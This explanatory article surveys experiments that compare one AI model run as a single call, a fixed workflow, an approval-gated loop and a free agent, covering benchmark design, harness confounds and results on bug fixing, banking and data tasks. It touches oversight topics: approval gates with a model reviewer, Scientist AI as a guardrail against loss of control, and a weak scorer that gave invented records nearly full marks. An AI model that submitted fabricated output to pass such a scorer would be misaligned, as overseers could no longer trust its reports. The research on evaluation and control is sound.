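# Comparing autonomous and bounded configurations of the same AI model

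## What does it mean to compare configurations of one model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies build different products on the same model, such as a chat window, a script that sorts customer emails, or a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands for an hour without supervision. These products differ in how much they let the model decide. Comparing configurations of one model means running it in two or more such arrangements on the same tasks and measuring how much the results differ. Researchers do this to learn how the model's freedom to act affects results on a given kind of task, separately from how good the model is.

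### Model, harness and benchmark

The *base model* is the trained language model that every configuration in the experiment calls. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout. It reads and writes *tokens*, pieces of text about the length of a short word. Providers bill by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number at once. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes a model on its own as answering one prompt and stopping, with no loop and no memory between calls. To read a file or search the web, the model writes a *tool call*, a short structured message naming a tool and its inputs. Another program has to run the tool and put the result into the model's next prompt.

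That program is part of the *harness*, the software around the model that builds its context (the text it sees), runs its tool calls, handles errors and decides when to stop. Many people call it a scaffold. Hugging Face keeps "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that executes, but notes that for products such as Claude Code, "harness" is used for everything that isn't the model. The broad sense suits experiments better because a change anywhere outside the model can affect the result. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the broad sense. It represents an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, model and harness, and gives the harness six jobs: supplying observations, managing context, running the control loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and verifying and governing what happens.

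A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, a trial is one attempt at a task and a grader is the logic that scores it. Anyone who evaluates "an agent", the guide's engineers add, is evaluating the harness and the model together. Three benchmarks recur in this research:

- **SWE-bench** (repository bugs): Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub, and a fix counts if the project's tests pass.
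- **GAIA** (assistant questions): Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions that usually take some browsing, file reading or calculation and have one short correct answer.
- **τ-bench**, or tau-bench (customer service under a policy): Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, have a language model play the customer while the system under test follows company rules, then check the final state of the database.

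### One bug in four arms

Each configuration under comparison is called an *arm*, as in a clinical trial. Four arms cover most cases. To see how they differ, suppose a website's login page lets a user in when the password field is empty, a bug Anthropic uses to illustrate a coding task.

In the **single call** arm, the model receives one prompt and returns one answer, with no tools and no second turn. The whole codebase won't fit into a prompt, so a script first picks some files. The model reads the bug report and those files, then writes a patch, a text that lists the lines to change. If the faulty check is in a file that the script missed, the model cannot look for it. Jimenez and colleagues ran their first evaluations in roughly this way, using a keyword search to select the files. In almost half the cases, with room for 27,000 tokens, the search found none of the files that the real fix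 had edited. Claude 2, the best model they tried, resolved 1.96 per cent of the issues, and 4.8 per cent when the researchers gave it the right files. Results have since improved (on a later subset, SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reports a rise from 40 to over 80 per cent within one year), but a single call still depends on the person or script that selects what goes into the prompt.

In the **fixed workflow** arm, code written in advance sets the sequence of model calls and tool uses. For example, the first call might name the relevant files and the second might write a patch. The code then runs the tests, and a third call revises the patch if a test fails. The model supplies the content of every step, but the programmer chose the steps before seeing this bug. If the test output suggests that the real fault is in a shared library, the workflow has no step for opening it.

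In **approval-gated execution**, the model determines the order of steps, but some or all of its actions run only after a person, or a stand-in for one, approves them. For example, the model may need approval to open the login code, then to edit a line, then to run the tests. The person may approve the reading quickly and check the edit carefully, or reject the edit because it also changes how long users stay logged in.

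Under **full autonomy** the model chooses its own steps and tools in a loop and decides when it has finished. It opens the login code, writes a test with an empty password, confirms that it fails and makes the fix. It then finds that a missing password is also accepted, fixes that too and stops. The harness still runs every command and usually sets a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

| Decision | Single call | Fixed workflow | Approval-gated execution | Full autonomy |
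|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which files to read | Script | Model, when the code asks | Model, subject to approval | Model |
| What the patch contains | Model | Model | Model, subject to approval | Model |
| Whether to run tests while working | No tests available | Code | Model, subject to approval | Model |
| Whether the edit goes in | Experimenter's script | Code | Person | Model |
| When to stop | After one answer | Code | Model or person | Model, within an outer limit |

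The first three arms are *bounded configurations*, meaning that something other than the model decides the order of steps or whether an action happens. An experimenter can move one decision at a time from the model to the code or the person.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

The common distinction between workflows and agents goes back to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a post by the engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. They called both "agentic systems". In workflows, models and tools run "through predefined code paths", while in agents, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The programmer Simon Willison (2024) welcomed the post in a December blog note, also titled *Building effective agents*, because most people who said "agent" assumed that everyone else shared their definition. The terms spread quickly into developers' manuals. *Building Effective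 Agents*, in the documentation of the software framework Spring AI, repeats the distinction nearly word for word.

The post's examples show that the line between workflows and agents is not sharp. In one workflow pattern, prompt chaining, the output of each call goes to the next in a set order. In another, which Schluntz and Zhang call orchestrator-workers, a central model splits the job into subtasks and hands them to other model calls. The code determines that work will be delegated, but the model decides what to delegate, so it controls part of the flow. Schluntz and Zhang also describe agents that pause at checkpoints for human feedback. They advise starting with the simplest arrangement that works, and say that a well-prepared single call is enough for many applications.

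The four arms are therefore points on a range. Graded scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea teleoperation. Two recent scales grade different things. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints what the model writes. At higher levels, the model's output determines which branch runs, then which function is called and with what inputs, then whether the loop repeats. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank systems by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver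 to observer.

A fixed workflow that runs unattended sits low on the first scale and at the top of the second. An agent that must ask before each edit sits high on the first and lower on the second. Workflows and approval gates limit a model in different ways, so it makes little sense to ask which is "more bounded" in general. The labels also need care, since Mitchell and colleagues reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that write and execute their own code beyond preset constraints. They would place an agent with a closed list of tools one level lower, although most experimenters would call it autonomous.

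Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from the model's capability. Same-model comparisons rest on this idea. They keep the model, tools, computer and request the same (the request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and describe how the work would go at each level of autonomy. With the user as operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. With the user as consultant, the agent draws up the plan and the user comments on it. Feng and colleagues sketch these scenes without measuring anything, but running each one many times and scoring the results would make them an experiment.

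### Why measure the difference

Part of the interest in these comparisons comes from proposals to build AI that does not act on its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that dangerous agency requires affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Each comes in degrees, and they claim that removing any one would deal with most ways of losing control. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", has no goals by design, and its affordances are limited to returning the probability of an answer to a given question. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the harm in an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026), a more recent restatement, gives an example with the structure of approval-gated execution, in which an agentic scaffold proposes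 to deploy a software patch and a non-agentic predictor serves as the gate by forecasting the consequences.

Any such limit may reduce performance. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider the objection that competitive systems may have to run experiments, gather information and adapt, which would put a non-agentic system at a disadvantage. They reply that explicit, audited scaffold code or human processes can supply the agency while the predictor stays non-agentic. This is a reasonable answer about where agency could go, but it doesn't establish how well the resulting system would work, and their paper doesn't cover the design of a version with full tool use. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to avoid full autonomy and argue that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit. How good that balance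 is depends partly on how much benefit the last step to full autonomy adds, which can be measured.

Comparing configurations of one ordinary model can estimate what is lost by restricting what a system may do and who directs it, but not what is lost by changing how it is trained. Bengio and colleagues would train Scientist AI differently from the start, whereas a commercial model picks up goal-directedness from instruction tuning and from reinforcement learning on human feedback. Limiting such a model to a single call takes away its affordances but does not change its training. Training alone would not keep Scientist AI from being used as an agent, since Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next and have outside software carry out the answers.

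### Writing the comparison down

Comparing two different models cannot give that price. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a benchmark score as B(M, H), a joint product of model and harness. The scorer belongs in the notation as well, which gives

S(model, configuration, scorer),

the average score over a stated set of tasks and over repeated trials. The *gap between arms* is the difference when only the configuration changes:

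gap = S(m, c₁, g) − S(m, c₀, g),

with the same model m, the same scorer g and the same tasks in both terms.

Suppose model A scores 70 as an agent and model B scores 55 in a workflow. The 15-point difference combines the effect of autonomy with the difference between the models. If B would score 60 as an agent, autonomy adds 5 points to B's score and the model difference accounts for the other 10. If A would also score 68 in the workflow, autonomy adds only 2 points to A's score and the model difference accounts for 13. The two splits disagree because the models gain different amounts from the same change, which statisticians call an interaction. A reader who has seen only the 70 and the 55 can't work out either split. The harness's share is often too large to ignore. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points on one coding benchmark from a change of harness. For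 comparisons between models, they recommend either one locked harness for every model or a grid that varies both model and harness. A comparison of configurations is one row of that grid, in which the model stays fixed and the harness varies.

The comparison needs its third argument, the scorer, because a change of configuration can move one score and leave another unchanged. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared base models with scientific agents built on them. Compliance with harmful requests changed without a uniform loss in the ability to answer scientific questions, and some configurations kept or lowered the rate of harmful compliance. A scorer can also penalise a good result. Anthropic reports that on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better, and the grader marked it as a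 failure. An arm with more freedom has more chances to depart from the steps a grader is designed to accept.

Changing only the configuration is difficult because a model's name doesn't specify all the settings it runs with. On GAIA, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 64.2 per cent with a high reasoning setting and 56.4 per cent without it, in the same harness. An experimenter who raised that setting only in the autonomous arm could wrongly attribute a gain of nearly eight points to autonomy. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) use a controlled design to study a related question, whether several cooperating agents do better than one. They criticise earlier studies for giving the rival systems different prompts, tools or computing budgets. They held all three constant across 260 configurations and varied the model and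 the way the agents were organised. Compared with a single agent, the results ranged from an 81 per cent improvement on financial reasoning to a 70 per cent loss on sequential planning, so even a well-controlled difference applies only to the tasks tested.

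## Which arms make a fair comparison?

An agent usually differs from a single call in many ways. It has more information, more tools, a longer prompt, more calls to the model and control over its own steps. Any of these can contribute to a gap in results between the two arms, so an experimenter has to decide which differences to remove. That choice depends on whether the experiment tests one part of the arrangement or the whole.

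### One part or the whole system

A developer might want to know whether the model fixes more bugs like the login bug when it chooses its own steps than when code sets them. That difference is a *component effect*, the change in the score when one part changes and everything else stays fixed. To measure it, both arms need the same tools, files, spending limit and instructions about what counts as a fix.

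Another developer has to pick a product and wants to know which arrangement fixes the most bugs when a competent team builds each one. This developer needs the *best-system effect*, the difference between arms that each use the setup that suits them. A single call may need a long prompt with carefully chosen files, whereas an agent may do better with a short prompt and a search tool. Holding the prompt fixed here would handicap at least one arm.

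*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes two separate tests. The first removes a component and reruns the evaluation to show where a gain came from. The second compares the full system with a direct call, and with a direct call plus one retry, to show whether the system is worth its cost. Jarmak would keep an elaborate system only if it passes both.

What makes a comparison fair also depends on the question. A comparison that measures a component effect should keep everything else the same. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested agents that translate mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean. The researchers built each prompt from blocks, kept the blocks on the model's role and valid output identical in every arm, and changed only the block that lists the tools. If they had rewritten the instructions for each set of tools, better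 wording could have caused the difference in results.

Measuring a best-system effect requires building every arm properly. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) recommends comparing a new kind of agent with three strong alternatives: a mature human-led process, the same process with AI assistance, and an ordinary agent with the same tools. It warns against switching off caching or routine automated checks in the simpler arms to make the new agent look better. Jarmak applies the same standard to the single call, which should have at least the minimum prompt a team would put into production.

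Comparing a one-line prompt with an agent that a team has tuned for months can't measure either a component effect or a best-system effect. Too much differs to isolate one component, and the single call is too weak to represent the best bounded system. Milder versions of this problem are common. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) compared ways of repairing research code so that it reproduces its results. The researchers called the model Qwen3-Coder directly, using the fullest of their prompts, and then ran the same model inside two ready-made coding agents. The agents did better, which the researchers credited to "differences in interaction and control". The result is fair evidence that these agents beat this way of prompting, but it can't show that control was the reason, because ready-made agents also bring their own instructions and tools.

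### A ladder of arms

An experimenter can extend a best-system comparison to measure component effects by placing intermediate arms between the single call and the agent, each adding as little as possible to the one before.

| Step | What the second arm adds | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Single call → single call with the same information | The files and documents that the later arms can reach | The value of information |
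| Single call with the same information → fixed workflow with the same tools | Several calls, with tool results coming back in an order the programmer chose | The value of extra calls and feedback together |
| Fixed workflow → gated loop | The model chooses the order, and a person approves actions | The value of choosing steps, less the cost of the gate |
| Gated loop → free loop | Actions run without approval | The cost or benefit of the gate |

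Suppose a bare single call fixes 40 of 100 bugs, a single call with the right files fixes 55, a fixed workflow with the agent's tools fixes 66, and an autonomous agent fixes 70. Letting the model choose its own steps accounts for only four of the 30 additional bugs the agent fixes compared with the bare call. The other 26 come from information, extra calls and test results, all of which a bounded system can have.

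The "same information" arm should contain what is available before anyone acts, such as the bug report, the code and its documentation, but not test failures, which exist only after someone runs the tests. The arm is easy to build if all of this fits into one prompt. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics in Lean, tested two models on 230 tasks that each had exactly one missing proof. For each task, the models received the full local context and the textbook source in a single prompt, with no tools, no messages from the proof checker and no chance to revise.

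For a large codebase, the experimenter can record which files the free agent opened on a bug and put those files into the single call's prompt. This favors the single call, which benefits from the agent's search without having to do it. If the single call still performs worse, finding the files cannot explain the gap.

A careless version of this arm can do worse than giving the model no information. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an assistant for research groups that initially put the five best search results in front of every question. Accuracy fell below that of the bare model on both models tested, because the passages often lacked the answer and the model became less willing to answer from its own knowledge. A later version let the model decide what to look up. If this agent were compared with the five-document prompt, its measured gain would include recovering accuracy that the prompt had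 lost.

Moving from a single call to a workflow adds computation as well as structure, so a workflow that beats a single call may owe its lead to test results or simply to more attempts. Removing even one small part of a workflow can change both computation and structure. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), the full pipeline solved 57.5 per cent of a set of visual puzzles within two attempts. The figure fell by about six points without a private scratchpad for the model's reasoning. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the scratchpad helped by adding tokens or by separating reasoning from output.

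Moving from a fixed workflow to a gated loop changes two things, because the model takes over the order of steps and an approver is added. An extra arm, a fixed workflow whose edits need the same approval, completes a two-by-two grid in which either code or the model sets the order, with or without approval. The grid separates the effect of choosing steps from the effect of approval, and shows whether approval is a greater burden when the model sets the order. The comparison should also count the approver's time, as *Between Spark and Silicon* insists. If a language model stands in for the human approver, its behaviour becomes part of the treatment.

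The bounded arm needs an enforced limit, because an arm that only asks the model to stay within limits may not be bounded. *MuninAI* describes attempts to influence tool use by changing the prompt. One change raised the median number of tool calls from 10.5 to 20.5 per question without improving accuracy, and another reversed its effect within two runs. A counter in the code, set to 30 calls, brought the maximum down from 43 to 31.

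The extra freedom also has to exist in practice. Jarmak describes a benchmark task that looked ideal for testing a tool, but in a pilot run the agent worked for 41 turns without calling it, so both arms had received the same treatment on that task. The experimenter should exclude such tasks, but has to set the rule for doing so before seeing which arm won.

A component's measured effect also depends on what surrounds it. If a search tool helps only when another component summarises the results, removing the tool from the full system shows its value with the summariser, not its value alone. One way to guard against this is to make comparisons from both the simplest configuration and the full system. Besides testing a single request, *AutoformBench* removed one tool at a time from the full agent loop on a panel of 72 problems. With all the tools, three repeated runs solved 38, 36 and 38 problems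 with one model, and 43, 44 and 43 with the other. Each reduced version ran only once, so a drop of one or two problems would mean little.

### When the harness does the model's work

An arm's name is a poor guide to who decides what in it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) traced what happens to the outputs of model calls in 40 agentic systems. Overall, 48 per cent of the outputs reached a decision about control flow or ran as code, but the share ranged from 0 to 100 per cent among software engineering agents. So an experimenter needs a list of who makes each decision, like the one for the login bug.

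Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, drew up such a list for ComtradeBench, a benchmark that some of them had helped to build. In each task, the system under test downloads trade records page by page from a simulated data service. The service returns errors, duplicate rows and rows of totals. The system has to retry after errors, remove the unwanted rows and submit a clean set. The three tools stay the same throughout, but the researchers define three levels of *decision ownership*, meaning the division of the decisions between harness and model:

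- At **L0**, the harness retries, turns the pages, cleans the data and submits it. The model only fills slots in a template.
- At **L1**, the harness turns the pages and writes the final file. The model makes one decision, whether to retry or skip after an error.
- At **L2**, the model makes every decision, and must also write out the whole cleaned set of records itself.

The published leaderboard used L0. Kimi and Claude, frontier models from different companies, both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness accounted for almost all of the performance that the benchmark appeared to measure, which hid any difference between the models.

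The scorer also hid differences, because it checked the submission's format and the system's own report of its actions but never compared the records with the true ones. An invented set of records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set. The researchers therefore ran seven models on one task in a two-by-two experiment, with five random seeds per cell. They switched the harness between L0 and L2, and scored every submission with both the original scorer and F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when true records are missing or false ones are present.

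| Model | True F1, L0 → L2 | Original scorer, L0 → L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.987 → 0.902 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.987 → 0.948 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.987 → 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.987 → 0.781 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 → 0.400 | 0.987 → 0.614 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.987 → 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.987 → 0.523 |

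At L0, all seven models submitted identical files, so a better scorer alone cannot distinguish them. At L2, the original scorer gives the models different scores, but the scores are inaccurate. It places GPT-5, whose records were perfect, well below Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gives Llama more than half marks for records that were all wrong. Only true F1 at L2 separates the models correctly.

Zhang and colleagues read down the columns because they wanted to compare models. Each arrow instead compares two configurations of the same model. By true F1, four models did equally well at L0 and L2, and three did worse at L2, where they had to do everything themselves. The original scorer would have shown a loss for all seven, including the four that made no mistakes. No model could have improved at L2, because all of them already had a perfect F1 at L0. To detect a benefit from autonomy, an experimenter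 needs tasks on which the bounded arm sometimes fails.

The losses at L2 also have more than one cause, because the model has to copy out records as well as make decisions. Llama fetched about 83 per cent of the records at L1 but submitted none at L2. On a larger task excluded from the averages, copying out 750 rows would have exceeded the models' output limits, so no model could have scored above 0.46, however good its decisions. Giving the autonomous arm a tool for saving files would avoid this problem and show more clearly how much of the loss comes from the decisions themselves.

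The paper states a condition that carries over to comparisons of configurations. If D_claimed is the set of decisions that an experiment claims to measure, and D_model the set that the model really makes, then

D_claimed ⊆ D_model.

The model must make every decision credited to it. If it doesn't make one of them, the experimenter can either hand that decision over to the model or report the score as the whole system's performance. The second option is fine when the question is which system is best, because a workflow that beats an agent thanks to its programmer's good retry code is still the better product. It would be a mistake, though, to report the result as what the model can do under restriction when a script could have done the same. An easy check is to add an arm that runs a script with no model. If the script matches the workflow, the workflow's score contains almost no information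 about the model.

Handing a decision to the model makes for a fair comparison only if the model sometimes chooses differently and the choice affects the result. At L1 the models never chose to skip in 120 runs, so the arm behaved like a program that always retries. When the researchers capped requests, the models began to skip, but the choice did not always matter. With no requests to spare, retrying and skipping worked equally well, and with four to spare the choice mattered little, so the decision made a difference only in between. A pilot run with simple fixed rules, such as "always retry" and "always skip", can show whether a task leaves room for judgement before the experimenter runs the full study.

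The ranking also depended on how the researchers summarised repeated runs. In a larger set of 50 runs per model at L2, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0 and Haiku's scored 0.787. Only one of GPT-5's 50 runs scored 0, so the worst-case ranking could easily change with another set of runs. GPT-4o, fifth of eight models by average, failed more regularly. It began by asking for page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. In 14 of 30 repeats of one task, it then tried another page and succeeded. In the other 16, it repeated the rejected request, gave up and submitted no records. A workflow that starts at page 1 avoids this error, so some of the benefit of a bound may be preventing occasional total failures.

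### A single-call control in detail

Programming contests judge a solution by running it on hidden tests, and a wrong program can pass if the tests miss its bug. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests to catch such programs. To check whether the results came from the agent setup or the underlying model, they ran the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in two arms, one using mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent, and the other using a single call.

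A published table lists twelve points on which the arms might differ, and nine were the same. Both arms had the same base model, the same aim, the same rule about which inputs are legal and the same limit of 50 tests. Both started from the problem statement and one trusted solution, and worked from nearly the same checklist of useful kinds of input. Neither could see the wrong programs used for scoring, and neither learned during the work whether a test had caught a bug. Both could submit a program that generates tests instead of typing the tests out. Without this option, the single call could not have produced an input with 100,000 numbers, and the agent would have won merely because of that limit.

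The other three points define the agent arm. The agent could check a candidate test against the trusted solution, see the results of running code, and revise its work. The single call could do none of these. Its prompt also differed where necessary, since instructions for using tools don't apply to a model without them.

The researchers scored both arms on 62 wrong programs from 19 problems. The agent's tests caught 90.3 per cent of them, while those from the single call caught an average of 66.5 per cent over four independent samples. The difference is 23.8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7.4 to 41.7. The interval is wide because there were few problems, but it excludes zero.

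The agent had also had more chances to come up with different tests. To allow for this, Xie and colleagues combined tests from the four single calls into one set of 50. The combined set caught 79.0 per cent, closing about half of the gap. The remaining gap of 11.3 points has an interval from −10.2 to 33.9, so it could be due to chance. A developer who could make four calls and combine the results would have much weaker grounds for preferring the agent than the first comparison suggests. The study equalised the number of tests each arm kept but not the computation each arm used, so extra computation could still explain the agent's lead.

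In the same experiment, the researchers also tested something close to a fixed workflow. They rebuilt CodeContests+, an existing pipeline in which the model writes one program to generate tests and another to check that they are legal, and ran it with the same model. It caught only 41.4 per cent on average, less than the single call, and its four repeats ranged from 15.8 to 67.7 per cent. On four of the 19 problems, the model wrote a generator whose output its own checker rejected, which could leave the pipeline with no tests. This never happened with Claude Opus 4.8 as the base model. The low score is therefore evidence about one pipeline with one model, and only weak evidence about fixed workflows in general.

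This control compares a single call with a free loop given the same information, skipping the rungs of the ladder between them. It is one of the more careful comparisons of its kind, and it rules out the base model and the starting information as explanations. But the loop adds extra calls, execution results and control over the steps all at once. A workflow that has the same tools as the agent, runs the trusted solution on every test and asks for one revision would help separate the effect of feedback from the effect of choosing the steps.

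### A system comparison reported as one

Some experiments deliberately change several things at once, which is fine if the report says so. In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on structural engineering jobs, such as building a computer model of a steel frame from a written request and calculating how it responds to loads. In "automatic" mode, the agent could choose among specialised engineering skills, which are packages of guidance for particular kinds of structure. In "generic-only" mode, it had one general skill and the analysis skill that the job required. Across nine models, 50 jobs and three trials of each, agents completed 82.9 per cent of the jobs in automatic mode and 22.0 per cent in generic-only mode. Every model did better in automatic mode, by 40.7 to 84.7 percentage points.

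Both modes used the same jobs and models, and the statistical tests leave little doubt that the difference is real. Qin and colleagues still call it "a paired system comparison, not a causal estimate" for any one part, because automatic mode changed four things at once: how the system routed a request, what information about structures it gave the model, which intermediate files it expected and how it guided the checking. Pairing the jobs makes the size of the total gap more certain but doesn't show how much each change contributed. The researchers propose further experiments that would remove the parts one at a time while keeping the models, prompts, tools and jobs fixed.

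Another experiment replaced StructureClaw's own agent loop with OpenClaw, a general-purpose one, but kept the engineering tools. With the model GLM-5.2, automatic mode scored 97.3 per cent in the original loop and 96.7 in OpenClaw, and generic-only mode scored 36.7 in both. The gap of about 60 points was nearly the same in both loops, so for this model it seems to come from the specialised guidance rather than the loop. The model chose its own actions in a loop in both modes, so the name "automatic" could mislead readers into thinking that mode gave it more autonomy. Automatic mode mostly added expert guidance, which a fixed workflow could also supply.

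## What have direct comparisons of single calls, workflows and agents found?

Developers commonly expect workflows to do well when the steps of a job are known in advance, and agents to do well when they aren't. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which describes a system for assigning customs codes to goods, gives the usual reasons for using a workflow when the stages are stable: its results vary less, its faults are easier to trace and its costs are easier to control. Same-model comparisons partly support the expectation, but a few results contradict it, and most of the comparisons changed other things besides who chose the steps.

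### Bug fixing, from 2024 to 2026

The best-known workflow for fixing bugs is Agentless, which Xia and colleagues published in 2024. It has three fixed stages, so the model never decides what to do next. The model first narrows the repository down to the code that probably needs changing, and then writes several candidate patches. Agentless then runs the project's existing tests on each patch, along with new tests that the model has written to reproduce the bug, and chooses a patch by majority vote.

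Agentless competed well with the agents of its day. *Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared it with CodeAct, the agent in the open-source framework OpenHands, on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. The paper also tested its own method, DirectSolve, which puts as much of the repository as possible into one very long prompt and asks for a patch. The table gives the percentage of bugs each method fixed.

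| Model | DirectSolve (long prompt) | Agentless (workflow) | CodeAct (agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | not run | 36.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0 | 32.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not run | 45.2 | 58.0 |

The agent came last with three of the models and beat the workflow by almost 13 points with the fourth. This may be partly because some harnesses suited some models better than others. Xia and colleagues had designed Agentless for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it scored only 11.0 per cent when Jiang and colleagues first ran it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, because its code could not parse much of the model's output. After they reworked the pipeline, it scored 32.0 per cent. CodeAct got no comparable rework, so its 18.8 per cent may reflect a poor fit with the model more than a weakness of agents. For CodeAct with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini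 2.5 Pro, Jiang and colleagues used published scores and did not rerun the tests.

The configurations also made different numbers of attempts. DirectSolve and Agentless each produced eight patches per bug and submitted one, while CodeAct attempted each bug once. Jiang and colleagues describe DirectSolve as having no scaffolding, but it used Agentless's tests and vote to choose among its eight patches. It is therefore closer to repeated sampling with a good selection rule than to a plain single call. Only 21.2 per cent of the tasks fitted into Gemini 1.5 Pro's two-million-token limit unaltered, rising to 85.0 per cent after a script removed comments, tests and other files. For the rest, an extra call to the model ranked the files by relevance. DirectSolve cost an average of $2.60 per bug, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless.

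These differences limit what we can conclude about autonomy from the scores. But everything needed to fix a SWE-bench bug is in the repository before work starts, so a model can find the right code either by exploring the repository or by reading it in a long enough prompt. The experiment showed that, with the two Gemini models, the long prompt matched or beat both alternatives.

Agents have improved a lot since then. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that three recent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved 91 to 92 per cent of the 642 tasks in SWE-bench Pro v2 in an ordinary agent loop. On DeepSWE, a harder set of 113 tasks, the same three solved between 42 and 53 per cent. The experiment did not test a workflow, so it does not show whether a pipeline like Agentless could do as well using the same models.

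*XFlow* (2026), a system for writing a procedure as a program that enforces it, provides a closer comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 77.4 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, the minimal agent that Xie and colleagues also used, and 79.8 per cent with an XFlow protocol added, a gain of about 12 bugs in 500. The protocol is meant to make the agent follow basic engineering practice, such as running the relevant tests, which an instruction in the prompt can't guarantee over a long run. The result suggests that some enforced structure need not hurt a strong 2026 agent, but the protocol was added to the agent and did not replace it.

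### When the steps are known in advance

Customer service at a bank is a good test of the argument for workflows, because the bank's rules require certain checks before certain actions. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, built a simulated retail bank with a forty-section operations manual and ran four open-weight models of moderate size through 156 cases in each of five harnesses. Huyut fixed the hypotheses and tests before any run, and scored both the actions the system executed and the messages it sent. A case counted as correct if these included everything required and nothing forbidden.

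Two of the five harnesses, the pipeline and the tool loop, directly compare a workflow with an agent. In the pipeline, code first ran every relevant lookup, such as the identity check and the loan terms, and put the results into a case file. The model then returned one list of actions with a message to the customer, and a second list after the customer's follow-up. In the tool loop, the model had the whole manual in its prompt and called one tool at a time, for up to twenty steps.

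The pipeline handled 90.5 per cent of cases correctly and the loop 88.8 per cent. One model did equally well in both, and the others did better in the pipeline, by at most 3.9 points. Each model was tested on 156 cases in each setup, which gives each score a margin of error of about five points either way, so the result is best read as a near tie. The comparison was better controlled than most, because both setups used the same manual, role prompt and tools. However, in the pipeline the model didn't have to look things up or choose the order of steps, and the pipeline also used a different output format and fewer calls.

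Huyut had predicted that the loop would more often skip a compulsory step, such as checking identity before disclosing a balance. The models never skipped one in either arm, across 144 matched pairs of cases in which order mattered. Enforcing the order of steps is one of the main attractions of a workflow, but it added nothing here because the models already followed the order.

Most of the errors came from dates. A customer may withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and the models often miscounted the days. The pipeline got 69 per cent of these cases right and the loop got 67 per cent. Neither included code to count the days. Huyut suggests adding some, which either could use.

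A third harness added an approval gate to the loop, with a second copy of the same model in place of the human approver. This reviewer checked each message and each action that would change an account. The share of correct cases rose to 92.1 per cent and violations fell from 9.6 to 6.4 per cent, with no increase in wrongly refused requests. The harness used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. Correct cases rose from 69 to 88 per cent for disputed payments, but the reviewer did not help with the 14-day window, probably because it made the same counting mistakes.

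A fixed procedure can also make results worse. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 in a single agent loop with GPT-4.1 in six multi-agent workflows, in which several copies of the model play different roles. Each setup was run three times on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks of mathematics, reading, coding and similar skills. The single loop averaged 76.7 per cent, and the five workflows with fixed procedures averaged between 67.9 and 74.9. The sixth workflow, EvoAgent, which rewrites its agents' prompts as it runs, averaged 79.7.

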